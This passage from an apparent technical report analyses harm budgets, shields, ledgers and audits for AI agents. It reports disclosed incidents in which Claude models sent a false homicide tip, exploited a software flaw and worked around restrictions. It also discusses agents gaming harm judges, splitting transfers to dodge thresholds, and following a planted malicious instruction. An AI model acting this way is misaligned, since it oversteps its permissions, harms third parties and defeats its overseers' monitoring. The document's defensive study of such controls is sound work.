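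Estimates can go out of date quickly. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that an agent's behavior can drift within a single working session. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42 percent, and the decline began after a median of 73 interactions. Over 73 tasks, the office would expect only about 0.09 misdirected emails even at the tripled risk, so its record of mistakes would almost certainly look normal.

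### Charging before or after the action

The office can enter predicted harm before an action, in time to affect the next decision, but any error in the estimate then enters the account too. It can instead enter observed harm afterward, which doesn't depend on the estimate, but only once somebody finds the harm.

To isolate the effect of delay, suppose the risks are back to normal and the office enters the correct expected harm of every action, but does so 1,000 tasks (two days' work) late. Without the delay, the agent would earn 7.75 points per task in the long run at either value of *V* below.

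| *V* | Repeating pattern with the delay | Average value | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,333 direct, 4,000 checks | 7.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 1,025 direct, 521 checks, 2,083 referrals | 3.83 | 0.0156 |

With *V* at 0.01, the agent acts directly 1,000 times before the first charge arrives. The charges then push the queue to about 31, far above the referral threshold of 7, and the agent refers more than 2,000 tasks in a row. The queue then returns to zero and stays there until the next batch of charges arrives. Because the queue can't go below zero, any allowance unused during that time is lost. The agent loses half its usefulness even though every charge is correct.

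With *V* at 1, the queue only swings between 65 and 105, and the agent keeps the right mix. But the delay raises its peak excess harm from 75 points to 105, because the agent causes 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 points of excess before the office sees any of it. So the earlier case for a small *V* is much weaker when harm takes time to surface.

The office could combine the two methods by adding the predicted harm to the queue immediately, then adding or subtracting the difference once it knows the actual harm. It would need a rule for tasks where nobody reports anything. If the office subtracts the predicted harm after a week without reports, and the client discovers a leaked file in the second month, the queue will have been too low in between.

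### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" in the area. The page gave no description of the perpetrator, as Anthropic noted in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

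According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The department then found the tip in its records, marked as spam. No homicide investigator had received it.

Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. It judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier.

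A harm account probably wouldn't have charged for the tip in time. The instructions that ABC News quotes barred the model from logging in anywhere, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. A predicted charge based on those instructions could easily have been zero. An account of observed harm would have recorded no harm for 72 days.

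Even afterward, it isn't obvious how much harm to record. The tip did little damage because it ended up in spam, and the police didn't explain why it went there. If the office records only the harm that occurred, it gives the agent credit for luck. The expected harm of sending such a tip is a better guide to the next one, but to estimate it, the office has to guess how often a false tip reaches an investigator and what happens when it does.

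If the office's own mistakes took 72 days to surface, the agent would complete 36,000 tasks before the first correction. With the stale estimates above, it would cause 1,440 points of unrecorded excess in that time, equivalent to about 29 misdirected emails.

Some harm takes longer to find. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only because staff came across transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had already used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

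### Events too rare for the queue

Suppose the office allows one severe event per million tasks. Each event adds 1 to the queue, and every task subtracts one-millionth. The queue stays at zero until the first event, whatever the true risk. If the agent's real rate is ten times the allowance, the queue still has a 61 percent chance of being at zero after 50,000 tasks, or 100 days.

The first event raises the queue to almost 1, which then takes about a million clean tasks to drain, or about five and a half years at 500 tasks a day. Depending on *V*, the agent either carries on as before or stays restricted for much of that time. Neither response depends on whether the event was bad luck or the first sign of a serious fault.

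A reading of zero is also weak evidence that the agent meets its allowance. If the true rate is one event per million tasks, the chance of seeing no events in three million independent tasks is about 5 percent. The office therefore needs about three million event-free tasks, which take more than 16 years, before it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million. A single event raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks. If the office detects only half of all events, it needs six million tasks with no detected event.

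A developer running 10,000 copies of the agent would complete five million tasks a day and gather the evidence within a day. But the same allowance would then permit five severe events a day. The calculation also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful because copies of one model share the same flaws. A new model version would make the old record less relevant.

Counting warning signs would give the office more data. Suppose the agent tries to get around a restriction once in 10,000 tasks, and one attempt in 100 leads to a severe event. The office could count each attempt as 0.01 of a severe event, and the queue would start to respond long before a severe event happened.

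But the office has to know that only one attempt in 100 is severe. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 300 attempts without a severe event, which again takes three million tasks. Provoking the attempts in a sealed test environment would be faster and safer, but it helps only if the agent behaves there as it does in real work.

### Harm compared with what

Even with a complete record of outcomes, the office has to decide which bad outcomes count as harm done by the agent. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. Since nobody observes what the default would have led to, they average the harm over its possible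 results, given what did happen.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients:

- The first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway.
- The second treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent.

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 percent, so an account that counts deaths would record 20 per 100 patients for either. But the first treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, so its counterfactual harm is zero. The second kills 20 of every 100 patients, ten of whom would have recovered without it, so its counterfactual harm is ten deaths per 100 patients.

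Expected benefit minus expected harm gives the total improvement over the default. This is 30 lives per 100 patients for both treatments (30 − 0 for the first and 40 − 10 for the second), so an agent that maximizes it is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra λ × harm from the person's utility. The resulting score has the same form as the drift-plus-penalty score, with a fixed λ in place of *Q*/*V*.

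The definition also separates losses an agent causes from losses it doesn't. In another example, Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant finds a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant penalized for all variation in returns never makes this trade, and if the penalty is large enough, it cancels her investment. An assistant penalized for counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return. Similarly, an account that counted every loss would fill up whenever the market fell, even if the assistant had done nothing.

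The office example already uses a default, which is a person doing the task. Referral therefore has zero harm, even though the person sometimes makes mistakes. By the same logic, the agent's mistakes shouldn't count when the person would have made them too. Suppose the agent misdirects one email in 1,000 and a person would misdirect two. If the person would also have misdirected every email the agent gets wrong, the agent's counterfactual harm is zero. If the person would have sent all of those emails correctly, the harm is one mistake per 1,000 emails, or 0.05 points per email.

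We can't tell from the two error rates which case is true, because nobody sees both the agent and the person send the same email. Richens and colleagues assume a known causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, and discuss upper limits on harm for cases where the model is unknown. An office without such a model could enter the upper limit of 0.05 points in the account. It would be harder to justify entering zero just because the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do, since the clients whose files the agent leaks aren't necessarily the ones it protects.

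### Harms with no common unit

Richens and colleagues describe a person's interests with one utility function, which puts every outcome on a single scale. But a harm account usually covers many people and several kinds of harm. A false tip can waste investigators' time, mislead a grieving family or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and it isn't obvious how many misdirected emails would equal any of these harms.

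Separate queues let the office avoid some of these comparisons. It can limit disclosed records and lost dollars without deciding how many dollars a record is worth. If the estimates are correct and some policy meets all the limits with slack, the long-run averages will meet each limit. But the agent still has to choose between options today, and the rule compares them by adding up their queue-weighted harms, which implies an exchange rate between records and dollars that nobody chose.

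For example, suppose the queue for disclosed records stands at 5 and the queue for lost dollars stands at 200. The agent treats the loss of one dollar as equal to the disclosure of 40 records. Now suppose the office puts both on a common scale by dividing each queue, and each new harm, by its allowance. With allowances of 0.01 records and 2 dollars per task, a record has a weight of 5/0.01² = 50,000 and a dollar has a weight of 200/2² = 50, so one record counts as much as 1,000 dollars. Rescaling has changed the exchange rate between records and dollars by a factor of 40,000, even though the history and the allowances are the same.

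The office can set weights to get a more sensible exchange rate, though the rate will still change with the queues. People may reject any exchange rate for some harms. If no amount of saved time could justify a false accusation, the office should exclude the action before the agent scores its options, rather than give the harm a weight, however large.

### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody can read every transcript of a busy agent, so the office would probably use another AI model to judge harm. Suppose this judge catches 90 percent of misdirected emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of correct ones. If ten of 10,000 direct emails are misdirected, it flags nine of those and about 100 correct ones. If each flag adds 50 points, the account records about 5,450 points, although the true harm is 500.

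The office could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know their rate very precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 0.9 percent of correct emails and the office believes the figure is 1 percent, the judge raises about 99 flags in total and the office subtracts 100, which removes all ten real mistakes from the account.

Anthropic's search for further incidents gives some recent evidence about automated judges at scale. A first stage scanned the roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again, but four incidents are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and one that catches 70 percent would do so about 24 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about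 the four incidents before it began the wider search, so they are a weaker test than incidents nobody had seen.

A judge that is right on average can still produce charges that are too low, because the agent can choose actions with low charges. Suppose there are 20 equally useful ways to do a task, each with a true expected harm of 0.02 points. The judge independently rates each one at 0.01 or 0.03, with equal probability. The agent picks one rated 0.01, which almost always exists, so the account records half the true harm even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

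The virtual queue makes this problem worse by increasing the penalty for recorded harm. When *Q*/*V* is 75, undercharging an action by one point raises the agent's score by 75 points. An agent that learns from these scores could learn to prefer actions that the judge can't see or doesn't understand, and the incentive is strongest when the agent is already over budget. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a related habit. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviors in its October disclosure to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This doesn't show that Claude would evade a harm account, but an agent with that habit may try to work around a high charge too.

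An agent can also avoid charges by splitting up its actions. A single transfer of $4,800 may look normal, while five to the same destination can be a way of staying under a reporting threshold. A judge that looks at one transfer at a time might charge nothing for any of the five. Marín and Chaudhary argue that such cases require a record of earlier actions. A virtual queue alone doesn't provide one, because it adds up the charges without checking whether the actions are related.

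Letting the agent estimate the harm it causes seems especially risky. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that mistakes a real system for a simulation has no reason to predict any harm. A separate judge may make the same mistake if it is a similar model reading the same transcript.

### What caution and audits cost

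The office could respond by recording more harm than it expects and checking the results. Marín and Chaudhary propose a rule of this kind, which allows an action only if the agent's estimated ability to act correctly exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by a safety margin. They deliberately set the risk estimate high and accept that the rule will block some harmless actions. The estimate has three parts: changes in the agent's behavior, unequal treatment of different groups, and patterns that appear only across several actions. They leave an empirical test to later work.

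The table shows the long-run effect in the office example if the office multiplies its normal estimates by a fixed factor, assuming *V* is large enough for the agent to find the best mix.

| Charge compared with the normal estimate | Average value | True harm at normal risk | True harm if risks triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 7.75 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 × | 7.25 | 0.013 | 0.04 |
| 2 × | 7.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
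| 3 × | 4.67 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Doubling the charges halves the harm and reduces the agent's usefulness by about 10 percent, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when the estimates are doubtful. Full protection against a tripling of risk reduces usefulness by 40 percent, and the office bears that loss every day, even if the risks never change.

High charges can also affect some groups more than others. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which a system has little data about a group, sets stricter thresholds for it, blocks more of its requests and then treats those blocks as further evidence of a problem. In the office, new suppliers could wait longer for every payment because the agent has little experience with them. If the agent always refers their invoices, it never gets that experience.

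Audits can correct the estimates directly. If people examine a random 5 percent of tasks, or 25 a day, and spend 15 minutes on each, the audits take about six hours a day. The agent must not be able to tell which tasks they will examine, or it could behave well only on those.

The auditors could enter 20 times the harm they find, to cover the tasks they didn't examine. This makes the account correct on average if they recognize all the harm in the tasks they examine. But one misdirected email would then add 1,000 points to the queue, and even with *V* at 1, the agent would refer every task for a month or more. It is probably better to use audits to update the estimates and keep entering expected harm.

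That update would be slow. After 40 days and 1,000 audits, the chance of having found at least one misdirected email is 33 percent if the risks haven't changed and 70 percent if they have tripled, so the office couldn't conclude much from a single finding. Auditing only the direct actions would find mistakes faster, but it would leave the agent's other choices unchecked.

Serious incidents take far more work. For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. One person working full-time would need about 77 years to review all 9.2 million flagged transcripts by hand, at one minute each. Human audits are therefore realistic only for a small sample or for the worst cases.

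Some checks avoid the delay by evaluating an action before it happens. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that flags attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm therefore ends a whole task needlessly, and the classifier doesn't protect against harm it can't detect.

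By the time of its October disclosures, Anthropic had gone further and cut off internet access for its evaluations, as Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". An office that can't measure an agent's harm could likewise suspend the activity instead of recording the harm as zero. The drawback for Anthropic is that its internal evaluations can't currently test how its models behave on the live web.

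## Adding a hard stop to each action

Even if the office measures every risk correctly, an agent with an empty virtual queue gives harm no weight and may take a very harmful action. A shield can prevent this by testing each action before execution and replacing any that fails.

A limit on total violation can't ensure that every step stays within its limit, as Zhang and Mo prove with a simple case. If a system exceeds its limit by 1 unit at the first step and never again, its total violation stays at 1 however long it runs. A drift-plus-penalty scheduler can behave this way.

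### Moving to the nearest safe choice

Zhang and Mo's scheduler divides a wireless link among several sensors, and each sensor's latest reading has a maximum age. In every time slot,

new age = 1 + (1 − refresh) × old age

where the refresh, from 0 to 1, depends on current conditions and on how the scheduler divides the link. If a reading is 6 slots old and its deadline is also 6, it needs a refresh of at least 1/6, since 1 + 5/6 × 6 = 6. Each sensor has a minimum of this kind, and a division of the link is safe if it meets all of them.

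The scheduler repeats three steps:

1. A learning algorithm proposes a division of the link.
2. If the proposal is unsafe, the shield replaces it with the nearest safe division (a projection, in mathematical terms).
3. The scheduler uses the safe division, observes the result and adjusts its next proposal.

The virtual queue no longer affects any decision. It only records violations afterward, as an audit record, and should always read zero.

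Zhang and Mo simulated four sensors with deadlines of 6 to 9 slots, in ten runs of 1,000 slots each. They designed the channel to draw learners toward unsafe divisions.

| Method | Slots with a missed deadline | Largest excess over a deadline | Average age of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a shield | 0% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Same learner without a shield | 41.3% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Drift-plus-penalty | 1.65% | 1.26 | 2.0 |

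The shield worked, but the drift-plus-penalty scheduler had much fresher readings on average. Zhang and Mo call this difference the price of safety, but the shield probably didn't cause it, because the learner without a shield had slightly older readings than the shielded one. More likely, drift-plus-penalty did better because it picks the best option for the current slot directly, while the learner adjusts gradually from feedback that the test made misleading. Drift-plus-penalty restricted to safe divisions might have combined fresh readings with no missed deadlines, but Zhang and Mo didn't test it.

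The guarantee also covers only the modeled ages. In another simulation, a random error of 0.005 in carrying out the chosen division caused misses in 47 percent of cases, though most were probably tiny. A safety margin slightly larger than the error's effect eliminated all the misses. An office could add a similar margin for errors in its estimates. If they might be off by 0.005 points and the cap is 0.05, the shield should block anything above 0.045.

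### When no safe action exists

A shield works only if there is a safe action to switch to. Suppose two readings are both 2 slots old with a deadline of 2, so each needs half of the link. Splitting the link equally meets both deadlines. But if the link can serve only one sensor per slot, one reading will be late whatever the scheduler does, and no safety margin can prevent that. Zhang and Mo suggest minimizing the largest excess in such cases, but their guarantee no longer applies.

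The satellite network in *Safety-Aware AoI Scheduling for LEO Satellite-Assisted Autonomous Driving* has this problem because it can't avoid every switch between satellites, so it may only be able to limit the average.

An agent can also reach a position with no safe action, because the shield checks only one step ahead. For example, an office agent moving customer records to a new system might pass every test until it has deleted the old copy and the new one turns out to have errors. Both continuing and stopping would then cause harm.

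Referral is usually a safe fallback in the office, as long as somebody is there to take the task. Language-model agents often have no such option. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had two small open models handle simulated airline and retail requests, with a second call to the same model checking each action. A blocked agent could try again, but after three rejections the system carried out the last proposal anyway. This kept the test moving, but the filter was therefore not a hard stop. Agents completed at most 21 percent of the tasks in which a block occurred.

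Blocking can also make agents more useful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used short programs to check proposed changes to airline bookings against the database. Without these checks, the booking tools would carry out a forbidden cancellation and give no error message. The checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 percent with gpt-4o-mini, and from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a smaller test with gpt-5.2. Nearly all of the gain with gpt-4o-mini came from one check, while another was right in only 5 percent of the cases it blocked.

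If one of these checks crashes, the system allows the action. That avoids needless blocks, but if a hard stop crashes, the system should block the action and use the fallback.

False alarms are still a problem. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a filter for computer commands that caught 95.8 percent of invalid ones but also flagged 10 percent of valid ones. Using only the checks that never gave a false alarm, the filter caught half of the invalid commands. Althoubi argues that wrongly refusing an action is usually better than letting an error through unnoticed, because the agent can respond to a refusal. This is a good argument, though it is weaker when the agent has no other way to do the task.

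### CPSS: a threshold from the remaining budget

A shield with a fixed cap has no memory, so many small harms can still add up. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), which sets a new cap before every action:

threshold = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × context factor

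The context factor is at most 1 and shrinks when conditions look riskier, such as in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the proposed action's cost exceeds the threshold, CPSS uses a fallback action.

Suppose the office agent has a budget of 20 points for 1,000 tasks, the same average as before. After 400 tasks it has used 11 points, which leaves 9 points for 600 tasks, or 0.015 per task. Several unfamiliar suppliers have just appeared, so the context factor is 0.8, which lowers the threshold from 0.015 to 0.012. Acting directly has an expected harm of 0.05, so CPSS blocks it. Checking first has an expected harm of 0.01, so it passes.

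The choice of fallback makes a large difference. Suppose the agent always proposes acting directly and the context factor stays at 1:

- If the fallback is to check, the agent checks the first 750 tasks. By then it has saved enough budget to act directly on the last 250, and its average value is 7.75, the best possible.
- If the fallback is to refer, the agent refers 600 tasks and acts directly on 400, for an average value of only 4.

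The virtual queue with a large *V* instead leads to direct actions first and cautious ones later. If the office shuts the agent down early, the agent will have used less than its budget under CPSS and more than its budget under the queue.

Tomashevskiy proves three results. If a fallback within the threshold always exists, every action stays within its threshold. Total cost is then at most the sum of the thresholds, so it stays within the budget if that sum does not exceed the budget, a condition called budget consistency. Finally, the average loss in reward is at most the share of steps on which CPSS intervenes times the largest loss from one replacement. In the referral example, this bound is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, which equals the drop from 10 to 4.

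Budget consistency can fail even for a careful agent. If the office agent causes no harm, its thresholds rise from 0.02 to 20 on the last task and add up to about 150 points. The CPSS formula doesn't need budget consistency, though other ways of setting thresholds do. It never allows an action to use more than the remaining budget, so the total can't exceed the budget if each action's harm is known and a fallback exists.

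The requirement to know each action's harm is harder to meet. If the office deducts expected harm from the budget, CPSS limits only total expected harm. If it deducts actual harm, one misdirected email uses 50 points and can take the remaining budget from 20 to −30. The threshold is then negative, so even a harmless referral fails the test.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when some probability of failure is acceptable, no shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with one safe and one disastrous action, and the limit on disaster is 50 percent. A policy that chooses disaster only in the first room meets the limit. But a shield in the first room has no information about what the agent would have done in the second,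 so it has to block some safe policies or risk allowing a policy that chooses disaster in both.

### The driving tests

Tomashevskiy tested CPSS in four simulated driving environments: merging, highway driving, an intersection and a racetrack. Each had four levels of change in traffic, from none to high. The safety signal was how close the car came to other vehicles or unsafe parts of the road, since collisions are too rare to guide each decision. The average collision rate fell by 91.6 percent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

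The only baseline was the same learned policy without a shield, so the comparison shows that filtering helped, but not that the changing threshold did. A fixed threshold might have prevented just as many collisions.

Some of the merging results also look wrong. At the three levels with changing traffic, the unshielded policy's collision rates are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254, while its minimum distances from other vehicles are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41. The matching digits suggest misprints, which could affect the overall average. As printed, CPSS lowered the collision rate only from 0.0254 to 0.0198 at the highest level of change.

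### The cost of an even split

Dividing the budget evenly can block an action whose value far outweighs its harm. Suppose the office agent's first task is worth 500 points and has an expected harm of 1 point. That harm is only 5 percent of the budget, but it is 50 times the threshold of 0.02. Even if the agent caused no harm on earlier tasks, the threshold would reach 1 only for the last 20 tasks. With a virtual queue and a penalty of 75 per point of harm, the task scores 425, so the agent accepts it.

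Research on planning under risk has found the same weakness. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Driving close to the wall saves more time at a corner than on a straight, so the car should take its risk at the corners. In a simulation in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), splitting the permitted risk evenly left the true chance of failure far below the 3 percent limit, while an optimized split brought it very close to the limit.

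*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) has a learner divide the remaining budget among possible futures. If the budget is too small for the proposed action, its shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated future cost. This is more flexible than an even split, but it limits only expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

A simpler option is to block an action only when it would use more than the whole remaining budget, as Jeong and colleagues' masks did. This guarantees the same total as CPSS and would allow the 500-point task. A virtual queue can spread the budget over time.

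### What a queue and a shield can promise together

The table assumes correct estimates of expected harm. The shields also need a safe action at every step.

| | Virtual queue | Shield with a fixed cap | CPSS | Queue with a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of one action | No limit | At most the cap | At most the current threshold | At most the cap |
| Average expected harm | Meets the allowance in the long run, if some policy can | At most the cap | Within the budget over a set number of steps | Meets the allowance in the long run, if some permitted policy can |
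| Usefulness with i.i.d. tasks | Within *B*/*V* of the best policy | Depends on the agent and the fallback | Depends on the agent and the fallback | Within *B*/*V* of the best policy that respects the cap |

To get the results in the last column, the office has to apply the cap before the agent scores its options. Suppose the cap is 0.03 points and the shield instead acts after the agent has chosen, replacing blocked actions with referral. When the queue is empty, the agent proposes acting directly, and the shield refers the task. Referral adds no harm, so the queue stays empty, the shield refers every later task too, and the agent never completes any. If the office removes direct action before scoring, the agent checks every task and earns 7 points each time.

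A cap also strengthens the queue's guarantee on usefulness, because it limits *B*. With a cap of 1 point, *B* is at most 0.48. Setting *V* to 1 then keeps the agent within about half a point per task of the best policy that respects the cap, and the agent can still accept the 500-point task.

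## Ledgers that refuse irreversible actions

Even with a cap on every action, a virtual queue lets harm continue at the rate set by the allowance for as long as the agent runs. For irreversible harm, such as a leaked file, the office can instead keep a ledger. The ledger has a fixed budget and blocks any action whose charge would exceed what is left.

A ledger takes the charge before the action:

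1. The agent asks to act, and the ledger reserves the charge if enough budget remains. Otherwise, it refuses.
2. If the action goes ahead, the ledger confirms the charge.
3. If the agent drops the plan before acting, the ledger releases the reservation.

The timing of deductions matters when several agents share a budget. Suppose an office may disclose 100 customer records in total and has 30 left, and two agents each want to send 20. If both check the balance before either request is deducted, both pass and the office ends up 10 records over its limit. If the ledger reserves the records when it approves a request, the first request leaves 10, so the ledger refuses the second.

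A queue would only increase the penalty on both disclosures, and a valuable enough disclosure would still go through. A ledger applies its limit regardless of value, so the recorded charges can never exceed the budget, however the agents behave and whatever tasks arrive. This guarantee doesn't require i.i.d. tasks or slack, but it does require that each charge be known in advance and that every refused action have a harmless alternative.

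### Charging for what nobody can undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact undo, those that somebody can compensate for at a cost, and those with no remedy. In the office, these might be reading a calendar, moving a meeting, placing a refundable order and disclosing a file. Once an agent has acted, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation. The only way to reduce it is to redesign the tools or delay irreversible steps. For example, the office could hold every outgoing email for ten minutes, which would give many misdirected ones an exact undo.

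Mohammadi charges each action for its residual loss, the loss that remains after refunds and other recovery. Nobody knows this loss in advance, so the ledger reserves a high estimate, the 95th percentile. If the estimate is right, the actual loss exceeds it one time in 20. A trusted service outside the agent sets the charges. If the service can't identify an action, it assigns the charge for the most expensive type the action might be.

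### Fifty purchasing agents

The purchasing agents from the start of this report come from Mohammadi's simulation. Fifty agents can each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner will tolerate a loss of $250,000 over a day of 1,000 time steps. On average, the owner recovers 75 percent of an order's value, and the ledger reserves 52 percent. The agents propose about 24 orders during most of the day. Then a price alert gives every agent a reason to buy, and they propose about 125 more over 50 steps.

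With only a cap and a rate limit for each agent, the fleet exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, but it never did with the ledger. Losses with the ledger averaged 0.48 times the limit, because a full ledger holds 52 cents for every dollar ordered, while the average loss is 25 cents per dollar.

The separate checks also got worse as the fleet grew. Ten agents stayed within the limit, but 200 exceeded it 9.7-fold and 1,000 exceeded it 48-fold, even though every agent obeyed its own cap. The ledger's result was about the same at every fleet size. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the separate checks let the whole amount through. The ledger stopped the transfer at $459,000, because splitting an order doesn't lower its total charge.

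A circuit breaker, which halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the limit, did much worse than the ledger because it acts only after the purchases behind those losses have gone through. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When losses took 50 steps to show up, they reached 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than with no shared control.

The ledger provided safety but delayed useful work. All the routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14 percent of those during the burst did. Once the budget was used up, later orders, including routine ones unrelated to the alert, had to wait for the next day's budget.

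The results also depend on correct charges:

| Change to the simulation | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges halved | 32% |
| Budget doubled | up to 33% |
| Attackers declare final transfers refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75 to 25 percent during the burst | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges corrected after 5 steps | 39% |

Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, so those two rows nearly match. With halved charges, the ledger reserves 26 cents per dollar ordered against an average loss of 25 cents, which leaves almost no safety margin. Charges that are too high are at least easy to notice, because people would soon complain. If charges were four times too high, the fleet could carry out only 5 percent of the value it proposed.

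The fall in recovery is probably the most realistic failure. When many agents buy for the same reason, they may all need refunds at the same time from suppliers who can't pay them. Charges calculated as if each order were independent don't account for this. Correcting the charges 10 steps into a 50-step burst was no better than never correcting them.

Mohammadi therefore separates two guarantees. The ledger strictly limits declared charges, but it limits realized losses only if the charges are right and allow for such shared causes. The study is a simulation with constructed prices, so it shows that the accounting works but not that anyone can set the prices well. It also leaves out refunds, so it probably overstates the lost work.

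Some evidence from real agents suggests that shared causes matter. Mohammadi analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a single malicious instruction planted in a shared resource led an average of 84 percent of agents to take the same external action, though they were working on different tasks.

### How much to reserve for a rare mistake

The 95th percentile works for purchases, where some loss is normal, but it can miss rare harm entirely. Only one in 1,000 of the office agent's direct emails causes any harm, so the 95th percentile of harm is zero and the ledger would never charge for an email.

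The table shows four ways to price the same email, and how many emails each would allow under a fixed total of 500 points.

| Charge | Points per email | Emails allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | No limit |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes | 1 | 500 |
| Largest possible harm | 50 | 10 |

If the ledger charges expected harm, there is about a 42 percent chance that 10,000 emails will cause more than 500 points of actual harm. Charging the largest possible harm rules this out but stops the agent after ten emails. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, looks like a reasonable compromise. Mohammadi mentions it as an alternative with better mathematical properties and says the ledger doesn't depend on the percentile.

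Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, approaches the same problem as an insurer would, by pricing every proposed action before it runs. The price is based on how much more loss the action could cause than a fixed safe default. The default for deleting a database table, for example, is to log the request. If the price fits the remaining budget, the system reserves that amount and issues a permit for that exact action. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default or asks a person.

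Chen's bound assumes that each reserve covers the action's loss with high probability, given everything that has happened so far. If the chances of a shortfall add up to at most α over all actions, then with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed total reserves at any point. This guarantee is much stronger than one about averages, but it requires much larger reserves. For 95 percent confidence over 1,000 emails, each reserve can have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling short. Mistakes are more frequent than that, at 1 in 1,000, so each reserve has to be the full 50 points.

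Unused reserves don't return to the budget. An email that arrives safely still uses up the 50 points reserved for it. Chen records the difference between the reserve and the actual loss to help set later reserves, but accepts that the agent will lose its authority sooner than its actual losses would require.

In a live test, three language models worked on a real database through this system. One task led them toward deleting a table that looked unused but wasn't, which the test counted as a loss of 1,350. The other led them toward deleting the wrong rows, a loss of 700. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs, but deleting the table would have used about 6,360, which far exceeded that budget. When the budget was 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in every run, and the third did so in two runs out of five. A ledger limits how much harm an agent may do, but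 the agent can still take a harmful action that isn't worth doing if it fits within the budget.

Chen's stress tests found a loophole in how the system assigned points. A $500 refund used 675 points, more than the budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons used none because each was under a threshold for small payments. Chen closed the loophole by adding up all payments to one customer and assigning 1.5 points to each dollar of the total above $50. Even then, an agent issuing coupons one at a time could hand out seven, worth $350, before the budget ran out. The system therefore counts the points for the whole bundle before it allows the first coupon. The tests don't check whether reserves cover losses as often as the bound assumes, which Chen leaves to later work.

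### Agents that create other agents

Some agents divide their work among sub-agents, which may create more of their own. If every new sub-agent reserves part of the harm budget, a broad search soon becomes impossible. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, in which a sub-agent reserves part of the budget only when it gets the power to do irreversible harm. Until then, it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where outside controls make that harm impossible.

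The budget, δ, is a limit on the probability that anything catastrophic happens during the whole job. Before approving action *i*, the system sets a charge *a<sub>i</sub>* that is at least the action's probability of catastrophe, given the full history. It refuses any charge that would take the total above δ. The proof takes one line:

chance of any catastrophe ≤ sum of the separate chances ≤ expected total of the charges ≤ δ

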